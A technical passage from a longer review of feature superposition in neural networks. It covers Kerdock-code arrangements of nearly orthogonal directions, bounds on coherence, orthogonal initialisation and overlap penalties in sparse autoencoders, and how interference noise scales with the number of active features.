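Every overlap among these 12 directions is 0 or 1/2 in absolute value. For example, the first vectors of the second and third bases agree in three coordinates and differ in one, so their overlap is (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2.

The same construction gives larger sets. The first basis is again the axes, and the second consists of perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ±1/√D. Flipping the signs of the same chosen coordinates in every vector of the second basis produces another basis. The sign patterns are difficult to choose because the coordinate-by-coordinate product of any two, rescaled to length 1, must overlap with every vector in the second basis by exactly 1/√D in size.

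Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, supply D/2 suitable patterns when D is a power of 4. Calderbank, Cameron and colleagues (1997) explain how the codes relate to the geometry in *Z4-Kerdock codes, orthogonal spreads, and extremal Euclidean line-sets*. Tanaka (2009), in lecture slides with the same title, counts 2^m + 1 bases in D = 2^(m+1) dimensions, for odd m. Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues (2018) prove in *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* that a real D-dimensional space has at most D/2 + 1 such bases, so the Kerdock construction is the largest possible.

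At D = 1,024 there are 513 bases, or 525,312 directions, and no overlap exceeds 1/32, or 0.03125. The Welch bound for that many directions is 0.03122. Random directions have a mean max overlap of 0.152, nearly five times that of the arranged set, and a coherence of about 0.21, nearly seven times that of the arranged set. At D = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the construction gives 8.4 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/64.

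Boykin and colleagues show that a width that is not a perfect square, such as 768, has at most two mutually unbiased bases. However, 768 dimensions can be split into three perpendicular blocks of 256, which is a power of 4. Each block has room for 129 bases, or 33,024 directions, with overlaps of at most 1/16. Directions in different blocks don't overlap. The three blocks therefore hold 99,072 directions with a coherence of 0.0625, and the benchmark needs only 16,384.

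With this arrangement, an active feature of value 5 would shift the reading of its closest neighbour by 0.31, compared with around 0.75 for random directions. The total squared overlap would hardly change. Dividing the 16,384 directions among the blocks as 21, 21 and 22 complete bases gives each direction a total of 20 or 21, compared with 21.3 for random placement. The arrangement replaces a wide range of overlaps, including a few large ones, with thousands of equal small ones.

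The block method also shows that the gain doesn't require a particular width. The largest power of 4 no greater than D is always more than D/4, so a network that used only that many dimensions could still hold more than D²/32 directions with every overlap below 2/√D.

### More than D² directions

The Kerdock sets contain at most D(D + 2)/2 directions, and the number of directions that can fit changes abruptly near their overlap of 1/√D. In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Alon uses the eigenvalue argument given earlier to derive a limit equivalent to the Welch bound, and applies it to tolerances below 1/√D. If every overlap must be at least 10% smaller than 1/√D, N cannot exceed about 5.3 times D. In 1,024 dimensions, at most about 5,400 directions fit at a tolerance of 0.028, compared with 525,312 in the Kerdock set at 0.031.

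Above D(D + 1)/2 directions, the Welch bound is no longer the best available. The Levenshtein bound, from coding theory, is stronger:

coherence ≥ √((3N − D² − 2D)/((D + 2)(N − D))).

Substituting N = D(D + 2)/2 into the bound gives exactly 1/√D, so no arrangement of that many directions can have a lower coherence than the Kerdock sets. For larger N, the bound rises towards √(3/(D + 2)), about 1.73/√D, though higher-degree versions of it continue to rise. The coherence of random directions keeps growing as √ln N.

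Explicit arrangements also exist for much larger feature counts, although their largest overlaps are well above the lower limit. *The statistical restricted isometry property and the Wigner semicircle distribution* (2008) describes a set of about p⁵ vectors, for a prime p, with overlaps of at most 4/√p. Each vector has p complex coordinates, which can be treated as 2p real ones without increasing any overlap. Taking p = 509 gives about 34 trillion directions in 1,018 real dimensions, with a coherence of at most 0.177.

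The table compares these sets with random directions. The lower limit is the Welch bound in the first row and the Levenshtein bound in the others.

| D | N | Lower limit on coherence | Arranged set, coherence | Random, mean max overlap | Random, coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.149 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 525,312 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.12 |
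| 1,018 | 34 trillion | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.33 |

With 34 trillion directions, the arranged set's worst overlap is still a quarter below the mean max overlap of a random set, and a little over half the random set's coherence. This is a much smaller advantage than the Kerdock sets have. Better arrangements could exist, because the lower limit on the worst overlap is only 0.054.

Alon also proves a bound that covers very large N. The method is to raise every entry of the table G to the power k, which shrinks an overlap of e to e^k. The new table has a higher rank than the old one, but a simple formula in D and k limits the increase. Applying the eigenvalue argument to the new table, with k chosen to suit N and e, gives

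D ≥ c ln N / (e² ln(1/e)),

for some positive constant c and any tolerance e between 1/√N and 1/2. Without the factor ln(1/e), this would have the same form as the achievable result e = √(2 ln N / D). *Dictionary descent in optimization* (2015) states the gap in terms of the number of directions: the maximum lies between a constant times exp(De²/2) and exp(C De² ln(2/e)), where C is another constant.

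For a given N, these results don't rule out arrangements with overlap smaller than the achievable formula gives by a factor of order √ln(1/e). When e is near 1/√D, this factor is about 2 for a width of 4,096, ignoring constants. Neither source specifies those constants, so the bound shows how the limit scales but can't give a figure for a particular layer.

### Where the claim holds

Random placement is nearly optimal for total squared overlap whenever N is much larger than D. For mean max overlap, the measure Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, explicitly constructed sets do several times better than random ones up to at least about D²/2 directions. Beyond that, the known advantage shrinks as N grows through higher powers of D.

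The claim becomes roughly correct, up to the logarithmic gap in Alon's bound, when N grows exponentially with D at a fixed tolerance. But with a tolerance of 0.2 in 8,192 dimensions, such a count, exp(De²/2), is about 10⁷¹ features. The largest number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider is ten trillion, which is only about D^4.5 at a width of 768 and D^3.3 at 8,192.

Once N is at least 2D, the Welch bound keeps the coherence above 0.7/√D however the directions are arranged, so halving the worst overlap still takes about four times the width. Liu and colleagues make the same point about equiangular tight frames. A good arrangement can remove the extra factor of √ln N that comes with random directions. If N is a fixed power of D, the coherence can stay within a constant multiple of 1/√D. Only a layer with barely more features than dimensions can do better. For example, D + 1 directions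 can have overlaps of just 1/D.

This correction doesn't weaken the paper's argument that its benchmark is crowded enough. If a language model's features were arranged better than chance, their largest overlaps would be smaller than the random formula predicts, and the benchmark would be even more crowded by comparison.

However, a network that learned its features one at a time might not find the best arrangements. Boykin and colleagues construct a set of mutually unbiased directions with ±1 coordinates that has no room for another direction of the same kind, although much larger sets exist at some of the same widths. To reach one of those larger sets, the network would have to move directions already in place.

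## What orthogonal initialisation changes

"Orthogonal initialisation" can mean filling a weight matrix with perpendicular rows or columns, stacking several complete sets of perpendicular directions, or starting from random directions and reducing their overlaps by gradient descent. All three give starting directions that overlap less than independent random ones. However, none can make more than D directions perpendicular to each other, and when N is many times D they barely change the overlaps.

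### Perpendicular columns and overlapping rows

The feature directions are the rows of a matrix W, with N rows and D columns. According to the documentation for JAX, a numerical library, its orthogonal initialiser gives a non-square matrix orthonormal rows or columns (perpendicular and of length 1), depending on which side is smaller. When N is at most D, the rows are orthonormal, so the features don't interfere. When N is greater than D, only the columns are orthonormal. Each column holds one coordinate of all N features, so perpendicular columns don't guarantee that any two features are perpendicular.

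The three arrows at 120° show that a matrix can have orthonormal columns without having orthogonal rows. With the arrows as its rows, the matrix has the columns (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), which are perpendicular and have the same length. Multiplying the matrix by 0.82 makes the columns orthonormal, but the rows are still 120° apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5.

Orthonormal columns reduce the total squared overlap because they make the rows a tight frame. The rows' lengths vary by about 2.5% for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so rescaling the rows to length 1 leaves the frame only approximately tight. The rescaled rows still achieve more than 99% of the largest possible reduction.

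### Stacked random bases

A random orthonormal basis is a set of D perpendicular directions with a random orientation. If N is a multiple of D, we can stack N/D such bases to get N directions. Each direction has no overlap with the others in its own basis, and its squared overlaps with the directions in any other basis add up to 1. The total is N/D − 1 per direction, the lowest possible.

The mutually unbiased bases from Kerdock codes are also stacked orthonormal bases. The squared overlaps between a unit vector from one basis and the D vectors of another sum to 1, and the Kerdock bases are oriented so that all D overlaps are equal in size. Random orientations make the overlaps unequal, so the largest stay about as large as those between independent random directions. Nobody appears to have published a test of stacked random bases for initialising sparse autoencoders.

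### The benchmark's orthogonalisation step

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use gradient descent to place the features of SynthSAEBench:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions.
2. Compute the loss Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖ − 1)².
3. Take 100 gradient steps with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.
4. Rescale every vector to length 1.

The loss needs its second term, the norm penalty, because shortening every vector would reduce the dot products without changing any angles. The gradient of the first term with respect to wᵢ is 4 Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ, so a descent step moves wᵢ away from directions it overlaps positively and towards those it overlaps negatively. At the start, the part of this gradient that shortens the vector is about √(N/D), or 4.6, times as large as the part that turns it. The norm penalty limits the shortening, and the final rescaling undoes what remains. The paper does not state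 λ, which affects how far the directions turn in 100 steps.

However well the optimisation works, there is a limit to what it can gain. The expected squared overlap between two random directions is 1/D, and the lowest possible average over all pairs is (N − D)/(D(N − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. The largest fractional reduction is therefore

1 − (N − D)/(N − 1) = (D − 1)/(N − 1).

This is everything when N = D, about half when N = 2D, and only 4.7% for the benchmark.

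The table compares the starting points in 768 dimensions. The values are calculated, with the rows of the orthonormal-column matrix rescaled to length 1.

| Starting directions | Typical overlap, N = 1,536 | Mean max overlap, N = 1,536 | Typical overlap, N = 16,384 | Mean max overlap, N = 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent random | 0.036 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.149 |
| Orthonormal columns | 0.026 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.145 |
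| Stacked random bases | 0.026 | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

With twice as many features as dimensions, orthonormal columns shrink all the overlaps by about 29%, including the largest ones. Stacked bases achieve the same total by setting half of the overlaps to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, so the largest overlaps barely shrink. At the benchmark's size, the choice makes almost no difference.

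Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a mean max overlap of about 0.15, which fits both 0.149 and 0.145, so it doesn't show whether the 100 steps had any effect. Random directions are already nearly orthogonal in models with a large hidden dimension, as they note, but the share of squared overlap that optimisation can remove grows with width. For 16,384 features, it rises from 1.6% in 256 dimensions to 9.4% in 1,536, the range of widths they test. They also vary the features' correlations, hierarchy, frequencies and magnitudes, but don't compare the benchmark with and without the orthogonalisation step.

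The benchmark is part of SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The library also has an initialiser that makes the synthetic features exactly perpendicular, which is useful for checking whether an SAE works when features don't interfere. The example in Decode Research's *Synthetic Data* places 16 features in 32 dimensions.

### How sparse autoencoders start

*Refactor arch configs* (chanind, 2025), a proposed change to SAELens, would remove the choice of decoder initialisations. The decoder would always start with random directions of length 1 and the encoder as its transpose, so each latent would read along the same direction it writes. An SAE initialised this way starts with dot-product readouts and all their interference.

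Training can then separate a latent's encoder and decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two in trained latents. The similarity was lower for latents whose decoder directions had closer neighbours. The best probe for "cat" tilts away from the "happy" direction in the same way.

Other starting schemes are designed to match the data, even if the starting directions overlap more. Stevens describes blending randomly chosen activations with random vectors, and reports that Anthropic suggests a weight of 0.8 on the activations. Similar activations then produce similar starting directions. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a guide to training SAEs, notes that the outputs of attention layers occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions. It recommends starting the decoder inside the occupied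 subspace, and gives 384 dimensions as an example setting. Random directions typically overlap by 0.051 in 384 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in 768.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of how orthogonal and random starting decoders affect dead latents (those that never or almost never activate), feature recovery or absorption. Judging by the formula, any effect would be small. For an SAE with 73,728 latents on activations of width 2,304, the best possible start would have squared overlaps 3.1% lower than a random one, and training then changes the overlaps by far more.

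### Penalties that keep decoder directions apart

A penalty can keep acting after the first step. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added one to the SAE's training loss. For each decoder direction, the method finds the largest cosine similarity with any other direction, squares it, and averages the results:

(1/L) Σᵢ (maxⱼ≠ᵢ vᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where L is the number of latents and the vᵢ are decoder directions scaled to length 1. Unlike the benchmark's loss, this penalty targets the largest overlaps, which have much more room to fall than the total.

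Comparing every pair would be slow, so each training step divides the 65,536 latents at random into eight groups and finds each latent's closest neighbour only within its group. A given pair lands in the same group on about one step in eight. With 64 groups and the penalty computed only on every fifth step, training took 4% longer than without the penalty.

Orthogonal initialisation is mainly meant to reduce feature absorption. In the paper's example, a latent for "starts with E" fails to activate on "elephant" because the "elephant" latent already represents the first letter. One fewer latent is active, but the two latents' directions now overlap. If the two features are perpendicular and the "elephant" latent writes both equally, its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that of "starts with E".

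The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with a width of 2,304. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, and OrtSAE adds its penalty to this design. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. About 70 latents are active on average.

| SAE | Variance explained | Average closest-neighbour similarity | Absorption rate |
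| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |

For random directions, the average closest-neighbour similarity would be about 0.09. Ordinary training raises it roughly fourfold, while the penalty keeps it close to the random level. Absorption falls by more than half with the penalty, with almost no loss of reconstruction. It falls by a similar proportion in Llama-3-8B, from 0.148 to 0.070. Since OrtSAE and BatchTopK used the same data order and hyperparameters, this is good evidence that the penalty reduces absorption. But overlap can't be the only cause, because the Matryoshka SAE has more overlap than OrtSAE and much less absorption. These experiments also don't measure feature recovery, since the true features of a language model are unknown.

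A penalty may also separate directions that should overlap, such as the "December" and "Christmas" directions that Prieto and colleagues found. *C²R* (2026) objects that OrtSAE penalises all latents uniformly, which could destroy rare features early in training. Its penalty depends on both how much the latents overlap and how strongly they activate, and combining it with OrtSAE gave further improvements.

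Related methods penalise different dot products. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains an SAE with a penalty on the sum of all squared decoder overlaps. For decoder directions of length 1, this sum has the same lower limit as the benchmark's loss. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. This targets interference more directly, because what one latent adds to the activation would then not change another latent's encoder dot product. At most D latents can meet this condition exactly.

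High decoder overlap can also result from a badly chosen sparsity level. In toy-model experiments with no overlap penalty, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that overlap was lowest when the SAE's average number of active latents matched the true number of active features. At other settings, the latents mixed correlated features, which made their directions more similar.

### Autoencoders held near their random start

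An SAE's initialisation matters if its final directions depend on where they started. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found signs that many directions move little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

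They then trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, and others whose decoders stayed fixed. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

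| Decoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Automated ratings of the latents' interpretability also fell only slightly, from 0.90 for the fully trained SAE to 0.88 with the 0.8 limit. The paper concludes that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found a model's real features. Across two models and several designs, however, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

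The 0.8 limit also leaves the directions a lot of room to move. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having an overlap of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. This rules out a close match, but a direction within the limit can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any chosen feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two directions that start perpendicular can reach an overlap of 0.96 with each other. SAEs under this limit can therefore still learn a good deal about the features, and their directions need not stay nearly perpendicular.

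The fixed decoder is a stricter test, and its results cast most doubt on probing, where it scored only 0.05 below full training. On causal editing, one Llama-3-8B SAE that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Such tests would be unlikely to detect the small benefit of orthogonal initialisation.

Matching the starting directions to the data made a larger difference. Drawing the fixed decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations raised the variance explained from 0.430 to 0.570. The same change to a fixed encoder lowered the variance explained from 0.475 to 0.112. Dead latents were rare throughout, at 0.1% with full training, 0.5% with a fixed decoder and 1% with a fixed encoder.

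Korznikov and colleagues also measured recovery directly, using 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 features active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The features overlapped equally in both cases, so overlap alone can't explain why the BatchTopK SAE failed.

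The random initialisation also affects which features an SAE finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Agreement fell as the number of latents grew, but rose with longer training.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Random initialisation can make features overlap even when there is room to keep them apart. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues call this effect incidental polysemanticity. They trained a small autoencoder with a ReLU output and a penalty on the absolute values of its hidden activations. Training strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. The smaller weights therefore tend to shrink to zero, leaving the feature on a single neuron.

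With D neurons, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/D. In half of these cases the weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU can separate the features and both remain. N features form about N²/2 pairs, which gives roughly N²/(4D) shared neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096, which matched the experiments. Avoiding such collisions requires a number of neurons proportional to N², far more than the N needed to give each feature its own.

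Making the starting directions perpendicular would probably not prevent this. For example, (0.73, 0.49, 0.49) and (−0.69, 0.51, 0.51) are perpendicular to within rounding, but both have their largest weight on the first neuron, with opposite signs. Starting each feature on a different neuron would avoid the collision. Sharing a neuron did no harm in these experiments because only one feature was active on each training input. If both features were active together, their contributions would partly cancel.

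## Interference when many features are active at once

At the benchmark's size, one active feature typically shifts the reading of an inactive feature by less than 4% of the active feature's value. But about 34 features are active on each input, and a dot-product readout adds up all their contributions. The size of the sum depends on whether the contributions cancel, and therefore on which combinations of active features the layer has to handle.

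### The noise on one reading

Suppose that k features are active, each with value 1, and that all directions are random. The reading of an absent feature is then the sum of its overlaps with the k active ones. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/D. Once we fix the absent feature's direction the overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/D. The typical size of the interference is therefore

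noise ≈ √(k/D).

The readout of an active feature is 1 plus noise from the other k − 1 active features, which is almost the same noise an inactive feature receives from all k. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so quadrupling the number of active features only doubles the noise. Halving the noise requires quadrupling the hidden dimension. This noise doesn't depend on the total feature count N, because inactive features contribute nothing to it.

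For k = 34 and D = 768, the noise is 21% of the signal. If the active features have different strengths, the noise is √(Σⱼ fⱼ²/D), so a feature five times as strong as the rest adds as much variance as 25 of them.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the joint distribution of all N readings for directions with independent normal coordinates. Given the activation h, the readings of the absent features are independent normal variables with standard deviation ‖h‖/√D. Since ‖h‖² is close to k, this standard deviation is close to √(k/D), which matches the noise law. The result also means that normal tail probabilities give reliable error counts.

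### False detections in the worked example

A noise level of 21% is tolerable when reading a single feature, but it causes many false detections across 16,350 absent features. Suppose a feature is counted as present whenever its reading exceeds half the signal. An absent feature is falsely detected when its noise exceeds 0.5, which is 2.4 standard deviations and has a probability of 0.9%. That produces about 140 false detections per input. This threshold also detects nearly all of the 34 active features, missing one on about a quarter of inputs, but four out of five detections are wrong.

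The expected number of false detections falls to one when each absent feature has a 1 in 16,350 chance of crossing the threshold, which puts the threshold at 3.84 standard deviations. Solving 0.5 = 3.84 √(34/D) gives a width of about 2,000. At the original width of 768, the same false-detection limit allows only 13 active features.

The next table gives the width at which the expected number of false detections falls to one, for other feature counts and active counts.

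| Active count k | N = 16,384 | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁹ | N = 10¹² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 590 | 900 | 1,440 | 1,980 |
| 34 | 2,010 | 3,070 | 4,890 | 6,730 |
| 100 | 5,900 | 9,040 | 14,400 | 19,800 |

With 34 features active, increasing the feature count from 16,384 to a billion raises the required width only from about 2,000 to 4,900. However, the required width is proportional to k, the number of active features. Doubling k from 34 to 68 increases the required width as much as raising the feature count from 16,384 to about 36 million.

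The bell curve's tail gives a simple approximation. The expected number of false detections is roughly N e^(−D/8k), which falls to one at

D ≈ 8k ln N.

This limit is about 30% too high at the benchmark's size and 15% too high for a billion features. A post called *some costs of superposition* derives the same condition, k < D/(8 ln N), differently. It uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to set the typical overlap at √(8 ln N/D), then requires the resulting noise to be smaller than the signal. This argument makes two mistakes that happen to cancel exactly. It overestimates the typical overlap, which is really 1/√D, about nine times smaller here, and it allows too much noise, because noise just below the signal would cause thousands of false detections.

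### Guarantees for every input

The random-walk argument fails when the active features all overlap positively with an absent feature, because their contributions add up instead of canceling. In the benchmark, the 34 features with the largest positive overlaps with a given absent feature have an average overlap of about 0.11 if directions are random. If exactly these 34 features are active, the absent feature's readout is nearly 4, although its true value is zero.

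A guarantee for every input has to cover such cases. The simplest one uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap in the set. With at most k active features of value 1, no absent feature can read more than kμ, and no active feature can read less than 1 − kμ. A threshold at one half therefore never fails if μ is below 1/(2k). Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, prove this for a field that stores sets of symbols as sums of random vectors. For random directions, the coherence formula √(4 ln N/D) turns the condition into

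D ≈ 16k² ln N.

For k = 34 and N = 16,384, this guarantee requires about 180,000 dimensions, 90 times the width that gives one false detection on an average input. That is 11 times the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would use fewer dimensions and remove interference altogether. With 34 active features, the guarantee requires fewer dimensions than features only when N exceeds about 228,000.

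The coherence argument overestimates the requirement because it is based on every one of the 34 active features overlapping with the absent one by the largest amount in the set. For random directions, the true requirement, calculated from sums of 34 overlaps, is between about 46,000 and 68,000. That is still far more than 2,000, and it grows roughly as k² because k contributions of the same sign have a sum proportional to k instead of √k.

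Thomas and colleagues also prove an average-case result, in which the active set is fixed before the directions are drawn. A width of 8k ln(2N/δ) then keeps the chance of any false detection below δ, so the benchmark would need about 4,100 dimensions for δ = 1%. The figure of 180,000 dimensions applies when the directions are drawn first and must work for all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of 34 features. A layer can fail on an enormous number of these sets and still be right on 99% of them.

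In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) find the same separation for on-or-off features read by dot products, a bias and a ReLU. If each feature is active independently at random, and the directions form a nearly tight frame with low coherence, the readout finds the right set with high probability for up to order D/log N active features. With random normal directions, the readout works for every set only if the number of active features is at most of order √(D/log N). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, these two counts are about 300 and 17, ignoring constants.

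The arrangement of feature directions barely affects average noise, which depends on total squared overlap, but it matters a great deal in the worst case. The Kerdock set in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million directions and no overlap above 1/64, so any combination of up to 31 features can be active without an error. Random directions would need about 245,000 dimensions for the same guarantee on maximum overlap. Equiangular tight frames do similarly well, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that these frames handle every set of up to order √D active features.

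They also explain why such frames can't do much better. If all overlaps were negative, as with the three arrows at 120°, a ReLU would remove the interference on absent features whatever its size. But in a real equiangular tight frame with more than D + 1 vectors, at most one vector has overlaps that are mostly of one sign. So nearly every feature has many neighbours with positive overlaps, which raise its reading when they are active together.

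### Linear representation and linear accessibility

So far, each feature's reading and writing directions have been the same. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if both can be chosen freely. They distinguish linear representation, the additive model with writing vectors aⱼ, from linear accessibility. Linear accessibility requires each feature to have a fixed probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within ε of fᵢ for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

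A network could write every feature linearly and still pack so many together that no single set of linear probes reads them all accurately. Many discussions nevertheless treat being written linearly and being readable linearly as equivalent, because a neuron computes a dot product.

Their upper bound on the necessary width comes from a construction in which each feature vector has random entries of ±1/√D and serves as its own probe. If the coherence is below ε/k, the k contributions to any reading add up to less than ε. Random vectors achieve that coherence at a width of about 4k² ln N/ε², which is of order k² log N for a fixed error. Setting ε = 1/2 gives the 180,000 dimensions above, and ε = 0.1 gives 4.5 million.

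Garg and colleagues take the exponential growth of N with width as theoretical support for superposition. It does support superposition, but the exponent has k² in its denominator, so N grows slowly with width when dozens of features are active.

### Why better probes cannot avoid the k² cost

The lower bound on the width is of order (k²/log k) log(N/k) for any choice of writing and reading vectors. The proof shows that in any narrower layer, some set of active features makes the readout fail.

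1. Put the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ in an N-by-N table. Each diagonal entry must be within ε of 1, since a feature has to be read correctly when it is active alone. The table's rank is at most D, because all the vectors lie in D dimensions.
2. Alon's rank bound says that a low-rank table with a diagonal near 1 must have a large entry elsewhere. If D is too small, this applies to every group of N/(4k + 1) features, so each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
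3. Draw a graph with a link between any two features that interfere this much. No group of that size is free of links. Turán's theorem, which limits how few links such a graph can have, then implies that some probe picks up at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each.
4. Of those 2k features, at least k push the reading in the same direction. Activate exactly these. The probe's own feature is absent, but its reading is off by more than k × ε/k = ε.

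For k = 34, the third step gives a probe with 68 interfering features, at least 34 of which have the same sign. Applying Alon's bound to the whole table would give only one interfering pair, so the proof needs Turán's theorem.

Separate reading vectors don't help, because the argument uses only the rank of the table, which is at most D whether or not reading and writing directions coincide. They do allow features to be read even when their writing directions are very similar. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, then add 3a\* to each to get the writing vectors and 3b\* to get the reading vectors, where a\* and b\* come from the same nearly perpendicular set. (The 3 is one possible choice.) Any two writing directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the reading vectors still work because they are nearly perpendicular to the shared component, 3a\*.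 A feature's own writing and reading directions have a similarity of only about 0.1.

With this freedom, the guarantee allows for interference 16 times as large as before, so it requires 256 times the width. If all the vectors must have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's reading and writing directions nearly coincide, and different features' directions can't point the same way.

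The lower bound contains an unspecified constant and applies only when ε exceeds √5 k^(3/2)/√N. At the benchmark's size that threshold is 3.5, more than three times the signal, so the theorem doesn't apply there at any useful accuracy. With 34 active features and ε = 1/2, it applies only if there are at least 786,000 features in total. Shi and colleagues state the result for k at most of order log N, the regime that Garg and colleagues mainly have in mind.

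The lower bound is consistent with the Kerdock example, where a width of about 4k² was enough for 8.4 million features. In Kerdock sets, N grows only as a power of k, so log(N/k)/log k stays roughly constant and the lower bound is also of order k².

### What thresholds and negative biases buy

A neuron normally applies a bias and a nonlinear function after its dot product, but Garg and colleagues show that this doesn't change the worst case much. A ReLU with a bias switches on exactly when the dot product exceeds some threshold, so it can't separate inputs that the dot product fails to put in the right order. Their proof gives the same lower bound, of order (k²/log k) log(N/k), for on-or-off features that each have their own threshold. They state the bound for k below √N, but the proof as written applies Alon's bound to groups of N/(4k + 1) features, which requires N to be above about 4k³.

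On typical inputs, though, the nonlinearity makes a big difference. The table shows the total squared error over all 16,384 features in the worked example, where every active feature has value 1. The thresholded readouts output 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

| Readout | Squared error per input |
| --- | --- |
| Zero for every feature | 34 |
| Dot products | 725 |
| Best linear readout | 32 |
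| Dot products, threshold at 0.5 | 143 |
| Dot products, threshold at 0.77 | 7 |

Raw dot products do far worse than ignoring the input, because thousands of absent features each contribute a small error. The best linear readout is only slightly better than ignoring the input. Shi and colleagues prove that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear readout explains at most D/N of the total variance, which is 4.7% here. For a tight frame, multiplying the dot products by D/N achieves this maximum. The scaling reduces the error by shrinking every output to about a twentieth of its size.

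Shrinking all the readings by the same factor doesn't change which features read highest. If the threshold shrinks by that factor too, it makes the same detections as before, with a total error of 7. A linear readout can therefore explain under 5% of the variance of features that a threshold detects quite well.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.77, where the total is lowest, there are about two false detections and five missed features per input. Absent features outnumber active ones by 480 to 1, so it pays to miss a few active features in order to exclude many absent ones. The general formula that Li and colleagues derive, applied to single features, gives the width needed with the best threshold as

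D ≈ k (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(N − k)))².

When ln k is much smaller than ln N, the required width approaches 2k ln N, a quarter of the width needed with a threshold of one half. The reduction is smaller in the worked example, where a threshold of 0.67 needs a width of about 1,100 to give one false detection and one missed feature per input on average, compared with about 2,000 for a threshold of one half.

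According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), when the number of features N is much larger than the hidden dimension D, no linear readout can estimate feature values with error far below 1/√D. Thresholding can still recover on-or-off features perfectly, because it only needs the total interference to stay below the margin.

Biases help less when the strength of a feature matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, only B is active, and the readout for A must show that A is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the readout must not overstate the strength of A. A threshold handles alternating interference well because it only has to separate low readings from high ones, but it does nothing about simultaneous interference. In the worked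 example, a ReLU with a bias of −0.77 outputs about 0.23 on average for an active feature, with noise of 0.21 before the ReLU cuts off negative values. The output therefore shows fairly well which features are present but very little about how strong they are.

If a layer has 34 active features on every input, each active feature always has 33 others interfering with it, however rare any particular combination is. Gurnee and colleagues say that simultaneous interference should hardly matter for rare features because two independent rare features seldom coincide, which is right for one pair but doesn't account for all the other features active at the same time.

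### Errors that occur together

The average number of errors can also be a misleading measure of reliability, because a few inputs can account for most of them. Suppose later neurons detect pairs of features, such as "French" and "legal document", by adding the two readings and applying a threshold. If one absent feature happens to read high, all 34 pairs that combine it with an active feature may be falsely detected at once.

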